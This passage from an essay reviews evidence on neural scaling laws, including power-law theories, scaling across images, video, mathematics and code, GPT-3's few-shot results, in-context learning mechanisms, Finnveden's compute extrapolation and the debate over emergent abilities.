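A theory of why loss follows a power law might predict where the power law ends. One early theory, which Henighan and colleagues mention, relates the exponent to the number of dimensions along which the data vary. In this theory, loss falls more slowly with model size when the data vary along more dimensions.

Another group of theories explains the curves by power laws in the data. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow a power law, with a few words very common and most rare. The skills needed to predict text might have a similar distribution. If a model learns the most common skills first, and each skill lowers the loss in proportion to how often it is useful, the total loss falls along a power law. On this theory, a smooth curve could be the sum of many sudden improvements. The scale needed for AGI would then depend on how rare the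 necessary skills were in the training text, which the curve doesn't measure.

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) tested whether the data need to contain a power law for the loss to follow one. They connected about 8,000 points at random with about 50,000 links and generated sequences by stepping repeatedly from a point to one of its neighbors. They then trained a small Transformer to predict the next point in each sequence. Neither the network of points nor the sequences contained a power law, yet the model's loss still followed one as its size and training data increased.

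The Transformer could learn only a table of probabilities here for moving from one point to another. A power law therefore appears even in a task that requires no reasoning, so finding one in language is weak evidence that a model is on its way to general intelligence. But the result makes the curves' regularity less surprising, and it suggests that they don't depend on a particular feature of English web pages.

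In the same study, Barkeshli and colleagues questioned the formulas people use for forecasts. They found that the Chinchilla formula often fits worse than other methods and has little theoretical support, and that leaving out the irreducible loss can make an exponent look less than half its true size. In preliminary tests with a different way of adjusting the training setup as models grow, the best ratio of tokens to parameters was no longer constant, so the rule of 20 tokens per parameter may depend on the training method.

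These experiments used small models, so they can't show whether the largest recent ones remain on the curve. Companies publish few of the losses that would settle the question. Porian and colleagues, like Hoffmann's team, saw some curvature in total loss, but found it fairly consistent with a power law that levels off at an irreducible loss. No theory yet reliably predicts where the curves will stop. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a survey of deep-learning theory, that a scaling law can summarize what researchers observe without fully explaining its cause.

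### Progress after 2024

Developers increasingly turned to two uses of compute that the 2020 curves don't describe. The first is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps from successful attempts. This method needs problems and reliable checks instead of more human text. Because the method rewards success, a model can get better at solving problems even if its loss on ordinary text doesn't fall.

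The second is to spend more compute on each answer. A model can write a long chain of reasoning before it responds, or make several attempts and choose among them. Suppose it solves a certain kind of problem 20% of the time. If it makes ten independent attempts and a perfect checker picks out any correct answer, the success rate rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, while the model's parameters and loss don't change. Real attempts aren't fully independent and few checkers are perfect, so the gain is usually smaller.

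Reinforcement learning and the use of more compute per answer make it hard to test the 2020 argument against later progress. When a newer model solves problems that GPT-3 couldn't, the improvement may come from either method or from lower loss. Better scores on difficult problems are therefore consistent with two views. Someone who accepted the argument can say that the later methods work only because prediction had already given the model enough knowledge and skill. A skeptic can say that prediction alone wasn't enough and that researchers had to find something else.

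One method can also contribute to another. A developer can let a model work on problems for a long time, keep the best solutions, and use them to train its successor, which may also relieve a shortage of human text. The successor might give equally good answers with much less computation. Someone comparing the two models would then attribute the gain to training, although it began with the extra computation the first model used to answer.

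Public comparisons rarely separate these effects, because a new release often changes the underlying model, its later training and the test conditions at the same time. A fair test would vary only the compute used to train models to predict text, over several generations of models, and give each model the same reinforcement learning and the same amount of compute for answering.

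## Whether the same laws in other domains showed generality

Scaling curves for text alone can't show whether steady improvement with scale is a feature of learning in general or of English web pages. In October 2020, Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI looked for similar curves in images, video, pictures with captions, and mathematics problems. Four months later, Hernandez and colleagues measured how much training on English helps a model predict computer code. Some AI safety researchers took the results as a hint that the curves reflected something more fundamental than language.

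### One network design, four kinds of data

A Transformer can learn to predict anything that a researcher can turn into a sequence. Henighan and colleagues turned each picture into a list of numbers from 0 to 255, three for the color of each pixel, and the model predicted each number from the ones before it. A 32×32-pixel picture becomes 3,072 of these numbers, or tokens. Pictures of 64×64 pixels would have made much longer sequences, so a separate network first compressed them into 256 or 1,024 codes.

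The data were modest. The researchers shrank roughly 100 million web images to at most 64×64 pixels. The video was about 100 hours long, split into some 700,000 clips averaging about half a second each. For mathematics, a program generated problems in algebra, arithmetic, calculus and other fields, and the model had to predict the characters of the answer.

Henighan and colleagues changed little between domains apart from the network's shape. Language models did best when their width was about 100 times their number of layers. The best ratio for images and mathematics was about 5, so those networks were deeper and narrower.

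### Entropy and distance from the data

In each of these domains, the loss fitted a formula with two parts:

L = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

Here x is the model's size or its training compute, x₀ is a fitted constant, and α sets how quickly the power-law part shrinks. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which Henighan and colleagues interpreted as an estimate of the data's entropy, or inherent unpredictability. They interpreted the power-law part as an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss that arises because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones.

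Suppose a model predicts tosses of a fair coin and gives heads a probability of 70%. Its average loss is 0.780 nats. Of that, 0.693 nats is the coin's entropy, which no predictor can avoid. The other 0.087 nats is the divergence, which the model could remove by learning that the coin is fair.

This interpretation assumes that a Transformer of unlimited size, with unlimited data, would model the data exactly. For 8×8 pictures that seemed plausible, since models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats of the estimated entropy of 602 nats per picture. By the fitted curves, getting within 1 nat of the entropy takes about 1,900 PF-days for an 8×8 picture, roughly half of GPT-3's training compute, but 2.7 × 10²⁶ PF-days for a 32×32 picture. Henighan and colleagues didn't expect practical tasks to need such a perfect model, but the same formula can clearly give very different compute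 requirements.

### Which exponents agreed

The table gives their exponents for several kinds of data, with the increase in compute that each one implies for halving the reducible loss:

| Data | Exponent for compute | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.048 | about 2 million times (whole loss) | 0.73 |
| Images, 8×8 | 0.19 | 38 times | 0.64 |
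| Images, 16×16 | 0.16 | 76 times | 0.75 |
| Images, 32×32 | 0.10 | about 1,000 times | 0.65 |
| Images from captions | 0.15 | about 100 times | 0.70 |
| Video | 0.14 | about 140 times | 0.71 |
| Mathematics | 0.17 | 59 times | 0.69 |

Henighan and colleagues hadn't expected the best model size to grow as roughly the 0.7 power of compute for every kind of data. The 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of text therefore seemed to hold for images and algebra too.

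The other exponents differ widely. Text looks far worse than the rest partly because its formula has no irreducible term, so its figure is for halving the whole loss. The refitted Chinchilla formula, which includes one, puts text at about 49 times, close to mathematics. But even among pictures, increasing the resolution from 8×8 to 32×32 raises the figure from 38 to about 1,000. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the common form how much compute progress in a new domain will take.

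### Classification after the loss had flattened

The result that most helped the case for scaling came from image classification. Henighan and colleagues took models that could predict 32×32 pictures and trained them further to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard labeled collection. The pixel loss had almost leveled off by about 10 million parameters, because it was already close to its irreducible minimum. But classification error kept falling as a power law as the models grew well beyond that size, whereas large networks trained only on the labeled photographs overfitted.

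Judged by pixel loss alone, larger models would have seemed hardly worth building. The result supports Gwern's view that the last small reductions in loss can matter a great deal, and Henighan and colleagues suggested that much of a picture's meaning lies in those "last few bits". They also suggested that learning to predict pictures first may simply keep a large network from overfitting the labeled ones, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

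Later work confirmed that the improvement is predictable. In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) used small runs to forecast that a model with five times more compute would classify 46.39% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and when they trained it, it scored 46.41%. They also projected that predicting pixels one at a time would take about 10²⁴ FLOP to reach 80%, about 2,000 times what a method designed for images needed for comparable accuracy. The exact ratio is doubtful because the projection goes four orders of magnitude beyond most of their runs. Still, the projection suggests that a uniform method can work for vision but needs so much compute that developers go back to specialized ones.

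### Mathematics problems harder than the training problems

The result for mathematics was less encouraging. Henighan and colleagues trained models on computer-generated problems at difficulty levels 3 to 10 and tested them on levels up to 19. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but they also had a lower loss on the training problems. At the same training loss, models of different sizes did about equally well at every level, so size helped with harder problems only by improving performance on the kind the models had trained on.

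Gwern had suggested that a large enough network would stop memorizing sums and learn to add. A network that had learned to add should cope better with longer numbers than one that had only memorized sums, even if the two did equally well on short ones. If bigger networks were more likely to learn to add, size should have brought an additional benefit beyond level 10, but Henighan and colleagues saw none.

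This is only moderately strong evidence against Gwern's suggestion, because harder problems take more steps and the models had to answer without writing out any working. Even the largest model had less than a fiftieth of GPT-3's parameters. On the other hand, Henighan and colleagues left two types of probability problem out of their curves for the harder test, because all the models did poorly on them and the larger ones overfitted.

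Rohin Shah, who runs the Alignment Newsletter, was more impressed by how smooth the curves were. Mathematics seems to require reasoning, yet loss on it fell as steadily as loss on pictures. He suggested that "reasoning" might just be a name for a certain level of ability, which models would reach gradually. He acknowledged that no model had yet reached that level and that the trend could still break there, but he didn't expect it to.

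### From English text to Python code

Even if every domain has its own smooth curve, many domains lack the data to follow it very far. Hernandez and colleagues therefore asked how much data from one domain could substitute for data from another. They trained Transformers in three ways:

- on Python code alone;
- on English text, and then on Python;
- on an equal mixture of text and code in other programming languages, and then on Python.

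They varied both the size of the model and the amount of Python. Their measure of the benefit was the extra Python that a model of the same size would have needed from scratch, which they called the effective data transferred. For models that began with English text, it fitted this formula:

D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

D_F is the number of characters of Python used in the later training, N is the number of parameters, and D_T is the effective data transferred, in characters.

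In one case, a model with 40 million parameters was trained on text and then on 300,000 characters of Python. A model trained only on Python needed roughly 300 million characters to do as well, so the text effectively multiplied the Python data by about 1,000. The formula gives a multiplier of about 470. An error of a factor of two is tolerable in a curve that covers several orders of magnitude, but it shows how rough individual predictions can be.

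By this formula, making a model ten times larger multiplies the effective data transferred from text by about 2.4, roughly as much as a hundred times more Python would. With a small, fixed amount of Python, models trained from scratch soon stopped improving as they grew, while those trained on text first kept improving. This was encouraging for anyone who hoped large general models would need little data for each new task. Hernandez and colleagues also applied the formula to a model of GPT-3's size and speculated that it might help explain learning from examples in a prompt.

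The benefit shrinks as the amount of Python grows. Each tenfold increase divides the multiplier by about 6.6, and the formula stops fitting once data are no longer scarce. Earlier training can even do harm. Models with a million parameters did better when trained from scratch if they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. Some small models trained on text first never caught up with those trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times the data that should have been nearly enough. Hernandez and colleagues called this "ossification", as though the earlier training had hardened the network. They thought better settings might fix it and that large models might behave differently.

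To test whether the benefit came from Python hidden in the English text, Hernandez and colleagues added a known amount of Python to it. This had a larger effect than it should have had if hidden Python explained the original benefit, so they concluded that most of the transfer came from English. When half of the earlier training data was code in other programming languages, the estimated benefit before any training on Python rose about tenfold. This was less than they had expected, and they concluded that there is little substitute for data from the domain of interest.

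### Why the results looked like a general law

These papers showed curves for images and algebra similar to those for text. Because images and algebra share no vocabulary or grammar with English, it became harder for skeptics to attribute the curves to something special about language. Henighan and colleagues also found that the loss on single, randomly chosen images followed the same kind of curve as the average loss. They proposed that researchers focus less on the details of particular networks and more on what all networks have in common. They speculated that many abilities might lie on a continuous scale, with models gradually moving up it as they get larger.

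Generality across domains would matter a great deal to a forecast of AGI, because the strong scaling hypothesis depends on one design working almost everywhere. In the Alignment Newsletter's summary, Gwern's hypothesis begins with a scalable design that people can apply "fairly uniformly". Transfer between domains also suggested that abundant text might make up for scarce data elsewhere.

Asya Bergal, who reviewed Henighan and colleagues' paper for the same newsletter, thought smooth power laws were probably a feature of most models that learn by predicting data. She was much less sure that this meant transformative AI was close. Nobody had shown how lower loss in these domains would turn into performance on tasks that people care about. She doubted that any model developers then had the data to train would become transformative, even with 100,000 times more compute. She also pointed out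 that real-world robots had far less data to learn from than text and image models, although AI might eventually help researchers solve that problem.

### From one formula to one system

Henighan and colleagues showed that one design could learn many kinds of data, but they trained a separate network for almost every kind, so their best mathematics model couldn't recognize a photograph. They also used separate networks to generate images from captions and captions from images, because a single network that did both performed poorly in early tests. The shared design is useful evidence that developers need fewer new ideas, but not that skills learned in one domain will combine with skills from another.

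Combining text and images brought only a small benefit. The largest models that generated images from captions used only about 10% of the information in the caption, and raising this to 20% would take about 3 trillion parameters if the fitted trend held. When models generated captions from images, a 32×32 image gave the best model about as much information as two or three words.

The curves may also be regular for reasons unrelated to general ability. Barkeshli and colleagues found a power law even when a Transformer learned random walks on a random network, a task that involves no reasoning. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that the exponents for language models come mainly from components the models share. One of these is softmax, the function that turns a network's output into probabilities. They argue that softmax slows progress in a characteristic way when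 the right answer is nearly certain, whatever the data are about.

Liu and Gore present their explanation as a hypothesis and tested it only on language models. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) instead attributes the exponents to redundancy in the data, and presents this as the explanation for scaling laws. Neither explanation rules out AGI from scale, but under either one the curves could look alike without any common intelligence producing them.

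A formula that fits many curves can also reveal little about useful abilities. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) offers a single form of equation that describes how many network designs improve on many tasks, but a shared equation does not unify the systems themselves. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data on language models in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that performance on tasks closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. The smooth improvement on ImageNet was therefore real, but a poor guide to tasks in general.

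### What became of the shared exponent

The exponent of 0.7 was the most striking sign of a universal law, but later measurements were lower. Hoffmann and colleagues had already revised it to about 0.5 for text. Yan and colleagues measured 0.55 for 32×32 pictures, where Henighan and colleagues had found 0.65. Like Hoffmann and colleagues, they attributed the difference to losses taken partway through long runs, but Porian and colleagues found that this mattered little for text, so other errors may have contributed. A team that measures every domain in the same way can make the same error in each, so the agreement between domains is less impressive than it first appeared.

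Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, provide newer figures for text, vision and audio from 268 training runs. The revised exponents for the best model size are:

| Data and measure | Study | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Text, loss | Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.46–0.50 |
| Text, loss | Khandelwal and colleagues | 0.50 |
| 32×32 images, pixel loss | Yan and colleagues | 0.55 |
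| 32×32 images, quality of completed pictures | Yan and colleagues | 0.49 |
| Images with captions, loss | Khandelwal and colleagues | 0.50 |
| Audio, loss | Khandelwal and colleagues | 0.62 |
| Audio, loss | Earlier study cited by Khandelwal and colleagues | 0.37 |

The scaling laws for text and images still resemble each other, so the original observation had some basis. Audio is less clear, since two studies disagree about whether extra compute should go mainly into larger models or into more data. Yan and colleagues also found that the best split between model size and data depends on an image's resolution and on whether the model is recognizing pictures or completing them, so no single split is best for every ability.

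### Training one model on several kinds of data

By 2026, leading AI systems increasingly learned from text, images and audio together. This confirmed part of the 2020 argument, that one network can handle all three and that developers don't need a separate theory of vision or hearing to build it. It didn't show whether training on each kind of data makes the network better at the others.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023) reports over 250 experiments with seven kinds of data and models of up to 30 billion parameters. Different kinds of data could compete for a model's capacity, but the fitted law correctly predicted conditions in which this competition gave way to mutual benefit during training. This is the most favorable evidence for the idea that scale turns a collection of skills into a more general skill.

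Khandelwal and colleagues found more interference. They based their formula on runs of networks with up to 8.3 billion parameters that activate only some of their parts for each token. They estimate that in a mixture of a trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, the images cancel the benefit of about 51 billion text tokens. Text helped a model understand images but made it worse at generating them. Audio had no reliable effect on text or images.

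These results don't directly contradict the 2023 study, because in Khandelwal and colleagues' formula, sharing a network harms performance less as the network grows. Khandelwal and colleagues also warn that the exact figures depend on choices such as how a model divides sounds and pictures into tokens. But text and images did interfere with each other, which shouldn't have happened if learning about one domain automatically improved all the others.

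Some tasks need information from two domains at once, and training on each separately may not help with these. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) tested this with pictures of handwritten digits and recordings of spoken ones. One of the answers a model had to give was the last digit of the sum of a pictured digit and a spoken one, for which either digit alone is useless. Extra unpaired pictures and recordings never improved performance on the sum, although they helped with answers that depended on only one source.

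Even with paired examples, the model did no better than guessing until it had seen at least roughly 2,900 different pairs, with enough repetition. Ma and Narayanan found a similar delay when they trained a larger model to judge statements about two photographs. These were narrow tests with small networks, and the web supplies plenty of captioned pictures. For rarer combinations of skills, however, the separate loss curves could keep falling smoothly while a model remained unable to do the combined task.

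## Whether few-shot learning showed general ability

GPT-3 was a single network, unlike the separate ones that Henighan and colleagues trained, and it translated French, added numbers and answered trivia questions without any change to its parameters. Many people who shortened their forecasts took this as a sign that scale had produced a general ability to pick up new tasks. Others suspected that the examples in a prompt only indicated which existing skills to use.

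### Scores at eight sizes

Brown and colleagues tested all eight of their models with few-shot prompts, with one-shot prompts, which contain a single example, and with zero-shot prompts, which contain only an instruction. These are some of the few-shot scores, in percent:

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Removing inserted symbols | DROP (reading) | ANLI, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
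| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 12.9 | 32.1 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 18.7 | 32.5 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 24.0 | 30.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 25.6 | 32.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.8 | 6.6 | 29.7 | 33.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.9 | 11.0 | 29.7 | 33.1 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 27.3 | 32.3 | 33.3 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 80.4 | 67.2 | 36.5 | 36.8 |

In the symbol task, a model had to turn strings such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" back into words. In DROP, it had to answer questions about a passage, often by counting or subtracting. The DROP score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. In ANLI, the model had to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gets about 33%. People wrote the ANLI questions to fool earlier language models.

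DROP scores rose gradually with model size, but GPT-3 was still far behind the best fine-tuned system, which scored 89. Accuracy on three-digit addition stayed near zero in models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, then rose sharply in larger ones. On ANLI, seven of the eight models did no better than guessing, and the eighth, GPT-3, did only slightly better.

GPT-3 also scored 49.4% on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing gets 50%. Brown and colleagues tried several wordings of the prompt, but none worked. They thought GPT-3 might have trouble comparing sentences because it reads text in only one direction and can't go back over the first sentence after seeing the second. GPT-3 also had trouble with questions about everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in a fridge, and when given a word spelled backwards, it recovered the word less than 1%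 of the time.

OpenAI's researchers checked whether GPT-3 had memorized answers to arithmetic problems. They searched its training text for the three-digit problems in the test and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of the model's wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was calculating. The search covered only two ways of writing each problem, so it could have missed sums in tables, but those are unlikely to account for the model's 80% score on addition.

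Larger models gained more from examples, and this was the most important result for the argument. On analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, examples lowered the smallest model's score from 35.6% to 30.5% and made almost no difference at 13 billion parameters. They raised GPT-3's score from 53.7% to 65.2%, above the college applicants' average of 57%. Across 42 benchmarks, average few-shot accuracy also rose faster with model size than average zero-shot accuracy.

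This pattern depends partly on how one measures the gain. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, examples raised the smallest model's score from 0.64% to 1.72% and GPT-3's from 14.6% to 29.9%. GPT-3 gained 14 times as many points, but its score only doubled, while the smallest model's score increased by a factor of 2.7. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* that ten of the 42 benchmarks tested arithmetic, so the sudden improvement in arithmetic made progress on the average of all 42 appear to accelerate. When he gave each category of task equal weight, much of the late acceleration disappeared.

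### An ability nobody had trained for

GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next token, and nobody had designed it to learn from examples. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* described this ability as mostly absent from GPT-2. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern argued that if it had appeared just because the model was bigger, still bigger models might acquire other abilities that nobody had planned. He quoted Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind, whose team had been similarly surprised when networks with memory, trained on a series of related tasks, learned how to learn regardless of which design the team used.

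How far this supports a forecast depends on how new the ability was. GPT-2 had already shown a weak form of few-shot learning, answering 4% of Natural Questions correctly. Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that the ability would grow with scale, and they built GPT-3 to find out. Their result is therefore good evidence that weak abilities can become much stronger, but weaker evidence that larger models will develop abilities that smaller ones lack entirely.

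Botvinick's explanation also limits what few-shot learning shows about general ability. The web is full of lists, quizzes, glossaries and translated phrases, in which earlier items help to predict later ones. A network trained on such text predicts it better if it learns from context. Far less of the web records someone carrying out a project over several months, including the mistakes and changes of plan, so the same kind of training might not produce the ability to carry out such projects.

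### Learning a task or recognizing one

Brown and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from a prompt or recognized tasks from its training. They thought the answer varied by task and could fall anywhere between the two. Unscrambling words and using invented words seemed most likely to be learned from the prompt, whereas GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training.

With only an instruction, GPT-3 scored 21.2 for French to English translation on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. One example raised the score to 33.7, and 64 examples raised it to 39.2. Nobody can learn French from one pair of sentences, so the example must have made it clearer what the prompt was asking for. Examples had a similar effect on news writing. Given only a headline, GPT-3 often treated it as a tweet and wrote replies. Given three sample articles as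 well, it reliably wrote news, and people asked whether a human or a machine had written its short articles were right only 52% of the time.

Even the results that look like the best evidence of learning from examples have two possible explanations. When asked to remove symbols inserted between the letters of a word, GPT-3 scored 8% with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. It may have worked out the rule from the examples, or it may have already learned from messy web pages how to clean up text and needed the examples only to identify the task.

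Researchers later designed experiments to separate the two accounts:

- **Prompts without examples.** Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, replaced the instruction for French translation with a simpler layout that looked more like an ordinary bilingual text. A smaller GPT-3 model's BLEU score rose from about 19 to 33 without any examples, and adding ten examples to the new layout brought almost no further gain. They concluded that examples often serve to locate a task the model already knows.
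- **Shuffled labels.** Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models examples with randomly chosen answers, so that an enthusiastic film review might carry the label "negative". Accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and the models still did much better than with no examples. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing the format, the kind of text and the possible answers.
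- **Reversed labels.** Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, swapped every label consistently. Small models largely ignored the swap. A later OpenAI model descended from GPT-3 fell from 90% accuracy to 22.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it had followed the reversed labels.
- **Synthetic tasks.** Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a small Transformer from scratch on prompts made only of numbers. Each prompt contained inputs and outputs of a different linear function with 20 randomly drawn coefficients. On new functions, the network predicted outputs about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method.

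The second and third experiments are compatible. Random labels follow no consistent rule, so a model might reasonably ignore them and rely on what it had already learned about film reviews. The larger model did follow the rule in the reversed labels, but this required only a simple change to a familiar task. The result also concerns a successor to GPT-3, so it can't show how much of GPT-3's performance in 2020 was due to learning from the examples in its prompt.

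The synthetic experiment gives the clearest case of learning. Garg and colleagues calculated that their network was trained on at most 32 million functions. Storing them all and picking the closest match would have given an error of about 0.2 on their scale, but the network's error with 40 examples was below 0.001, so it must have computed something from the examples. However, it had trained only on linear functions, so it had learned how to learn just one narrow family of tasks.

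In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found that the same network design can either recognize familiar functions or learn new ones, depending on how many different functions it is trained on. Below a threshold in the low tens of thousands, their network treated a new function as a mixture of ones it had already seen. Above the threshold, it learned new functions almost as well as the best general method. This supports Gwern's idea that variety can force a network to give up memorizing separate tasks, but it is hard to count the "tasks" in web text or to say which side of such a threshold GPT-3 fell on.

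In 2024, Google tested its Gemini 1.5 Pro model on a real language, Kalamang, by giving it a grammar, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences. Kalamang has fewer than 200 speakers and hardly appears on the web. Google reported that the model translated into it about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, later found that nearly all of the benefit came from the example sentences rather than the explanations of grammar. So the model did learn largely new content, but it understood less of the book than Google's report suggested.

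Few-shot learning would still matter to an AGI forecast if the model only used the examples to recognize which of its existing skills to apply. Much office work consists of tasks that appear in some form on the web, and such a model could do a lot of it. But its skills would depend on its training text, and larger models wouldn't necessarily get better at problems that nobody had written about.

### What examples do inside the network

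Researchers have also looked for the parts of a network that make in-context learning possible. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) described attention heads (small units that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones) that continue repeated patterns. If "Janelle Okafor" appears early in a text, such a head responds to a later "Janelle" by finding the earlier one and making "Okafor" more probable. These heads formed abruptly early in training, just as models became better at using earlier text. The researchers showed that the heads caused this improvement in small networks, but their evidence for large ones was mainly correlational.

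Copying patterns can't explain how a model learns from a few examples to give the opposite of a word that isn't in those examples. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts with pairs of opposites and extracted a compact signal from a few attention heads. When they inserted this signal while the model processed a prompt with no examples, the model often produced an opposite. The signal therefore works like a label for the task, which fits the recognition account well.

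Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared pattern-copying heads with heads that carry task signals by switching off each kind in 12 language models. Switching off the task-signal heads reduced few-shot accuracy much more, especially in the larger models. Many of these heads had begun as pattern-copying heads earlier in training. This suggests that simple copying gradually develops into something more abstract, but it doesn't explain how a network builds the signal for a task that is new to it.

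De Wynter (2025) argued in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that in-context learning counts as learning in the mathematical sense, but in his experiments it generalized poorly to unseen tasks. Accuracy differed widely even between tasks with a similar formal structure. Both accounts from 2020 therefore hold in part. Models can learn from a prompt, mostly on tasks that resemble their training, and researchers still can't predict how far from that training a given model will succeed.

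### Finnveden's extrapolation

Whichever account is right, one can still ask how much more compute would bring few-shot scores close to their maximum. Finnveden estimated this in December 2020, in four steps:

1. He put each score on a common scale, from 0 for guessing to 1 for the best achievable result, which he set about five points above human performance where a human figure existed. GPT-3 scored 77.7% on Winogrande, a two-choice test of what a pronoun refers to. Guessing gets 50% and people get 94%, so its position was (77.7 − 50) / (99 − 50), or about 0.57.
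2. He grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories and plotted their scores against each model's loss. He didn't use model size because all eight models had trained on the same amount of text, which was far more than the small ones needed for efficient training. Their scores were therefore unusually good for their size.
3. He extended the trends with straight lines and with S-shaped curves.
4. He used the 2020 scaling laws to convert the loss at each point into parameters, data and compute, and priced the compute at 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

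Most categories improved at similar rates, and GPT-3 was roughly where the smaller models implied it would be. Near-maximum scores seemed to be at least a thousand times GPT-3's compute away. His judgments are set out here, with costs calculated from his price:

| Compute relative to GPT-3 | Cost at 2020 prices | Would scores be close to the maximum? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | about $130 million | He would be somewhat surprised |
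| 10,000 times | about $13 billion | Possibly |
| 100,000 to 1 million times | $100 billion to $1 trillion | More likely than not |

Better software would lower the last figure to perhaps $10–100 billion, even allowing for a shortage of data, and five to ten years of falling hardware prices would bring it to $1–10 billion.

Finnveden gave many reasons for caution. The method assumes that models with the same loss do equally well on other tasks, regardless of size. The two sets of constants in the scaling-law paper gave compute estimates that differed by a factor of two to five. Answers might also become expensive. At 2020 prices, a sufficiently large model would cost a cent for every word it read or wrote, about the same as paying a person $10 an hour to work at 15 words a minute.

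His larger doubt was about the benchmarks. Models often find statistical clues in a test that let them answer without the reasoning a person would use. He thought a model was less likely to be doing this if it did well on nearly all the tests with no more than 100 examples for each. He expected such a model to automate much customer service and routine assistance, but he thought it would probably remain much worse than people at many important tasks, and that it wouldn't automate most of the economy. Matching people's average score is also easier than matching their ability, because human scores on some tests are low only where the people who wrote the answers disagreed.

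Finnveden and Gwern drew different lessons from the same results. Gwern emphasized the abilities that nobody had foreseen. Finnveden saw a steady trend on most tasks and came to think it less likely that scaling alone would greatly surprise him, but also less likely that the trend would suddenly stop.

GPT-4 provides a rough check on Finnveden's estimates. It used about 64 times GPT-3's compute, by Ord's estimate, and OpenAI published its scores in 2023. It scored 80.9 on DROP, compared with GPT-3's 36.5, and 87.5% on Winogrande, still below the human 94%. On a set of difficult school science questions, it scored 96.3%, up from GPT-3's 51.5%. Finnveden would have been somewhat surprised to see near-maximum scores on all the tests at this scale. GPT-4 didn't achieve that, but it came close on some tests much sooner than his main estimate suggested. Better data and methods may again explain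 part of the improvement. Finnveden has since published two updates that add GPT-4 and other newer models to his graphs.

### Sudden gains and the choice of metric

Arithmetic, unscrambling and ANLI were the exceptions in Finnveden's graphs, and he didn't extend straight lines through them. He thought performance on arithmetic and unscrambling improved abruptly because they are narrow tasks with a trick that a model has either learned or not. Gwern blamed part of GPT-3's trouble with arithmetic on tokenization, which turns a number into one or more chunks that don't always match its individual digits, so the model has to learn which digits each chunk contains before it can add.

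*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected dozens of such cases. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' scores. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these jumps resulted from how researchers measured performance. More than 92% of the reported cases on BIG-Bench used one of two all-or-nothing scores. When GPT-3 models received partial credit for nearly correct sums, performance improved smoothly as the models got larger.

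The scores from Brown and colleagues show how this works. Suppose that a three-digit sum counts as correct only if three digits are all right, and that errors in the digits are independent. The accuracy on each digit is then the cube root of the accuracy on the whole sum:

| Parameters | Whole sum correct | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% | 11% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55% | 18% |
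| 6.7 billion | 0.9% | 21% |
| 13 billion | 8.4% | 44% |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 93% |

The last step looks much smaller in the right-hand column, especially for a thirteenfold increase in size. But per-digit accuracy still doubles between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, after rising only slightly over the previous fivefold increase. The choice of metric therefore explains only part of the jump. The calculation is crude, because carrying a one makes neighboring digits depend on each other and some sums have four digits.

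Other researchers found jumps in performance that remained even with partial credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues plotted test scores against loss for models of several sizes. On some tests, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value and then improved, even when the researchers used continuous measures.

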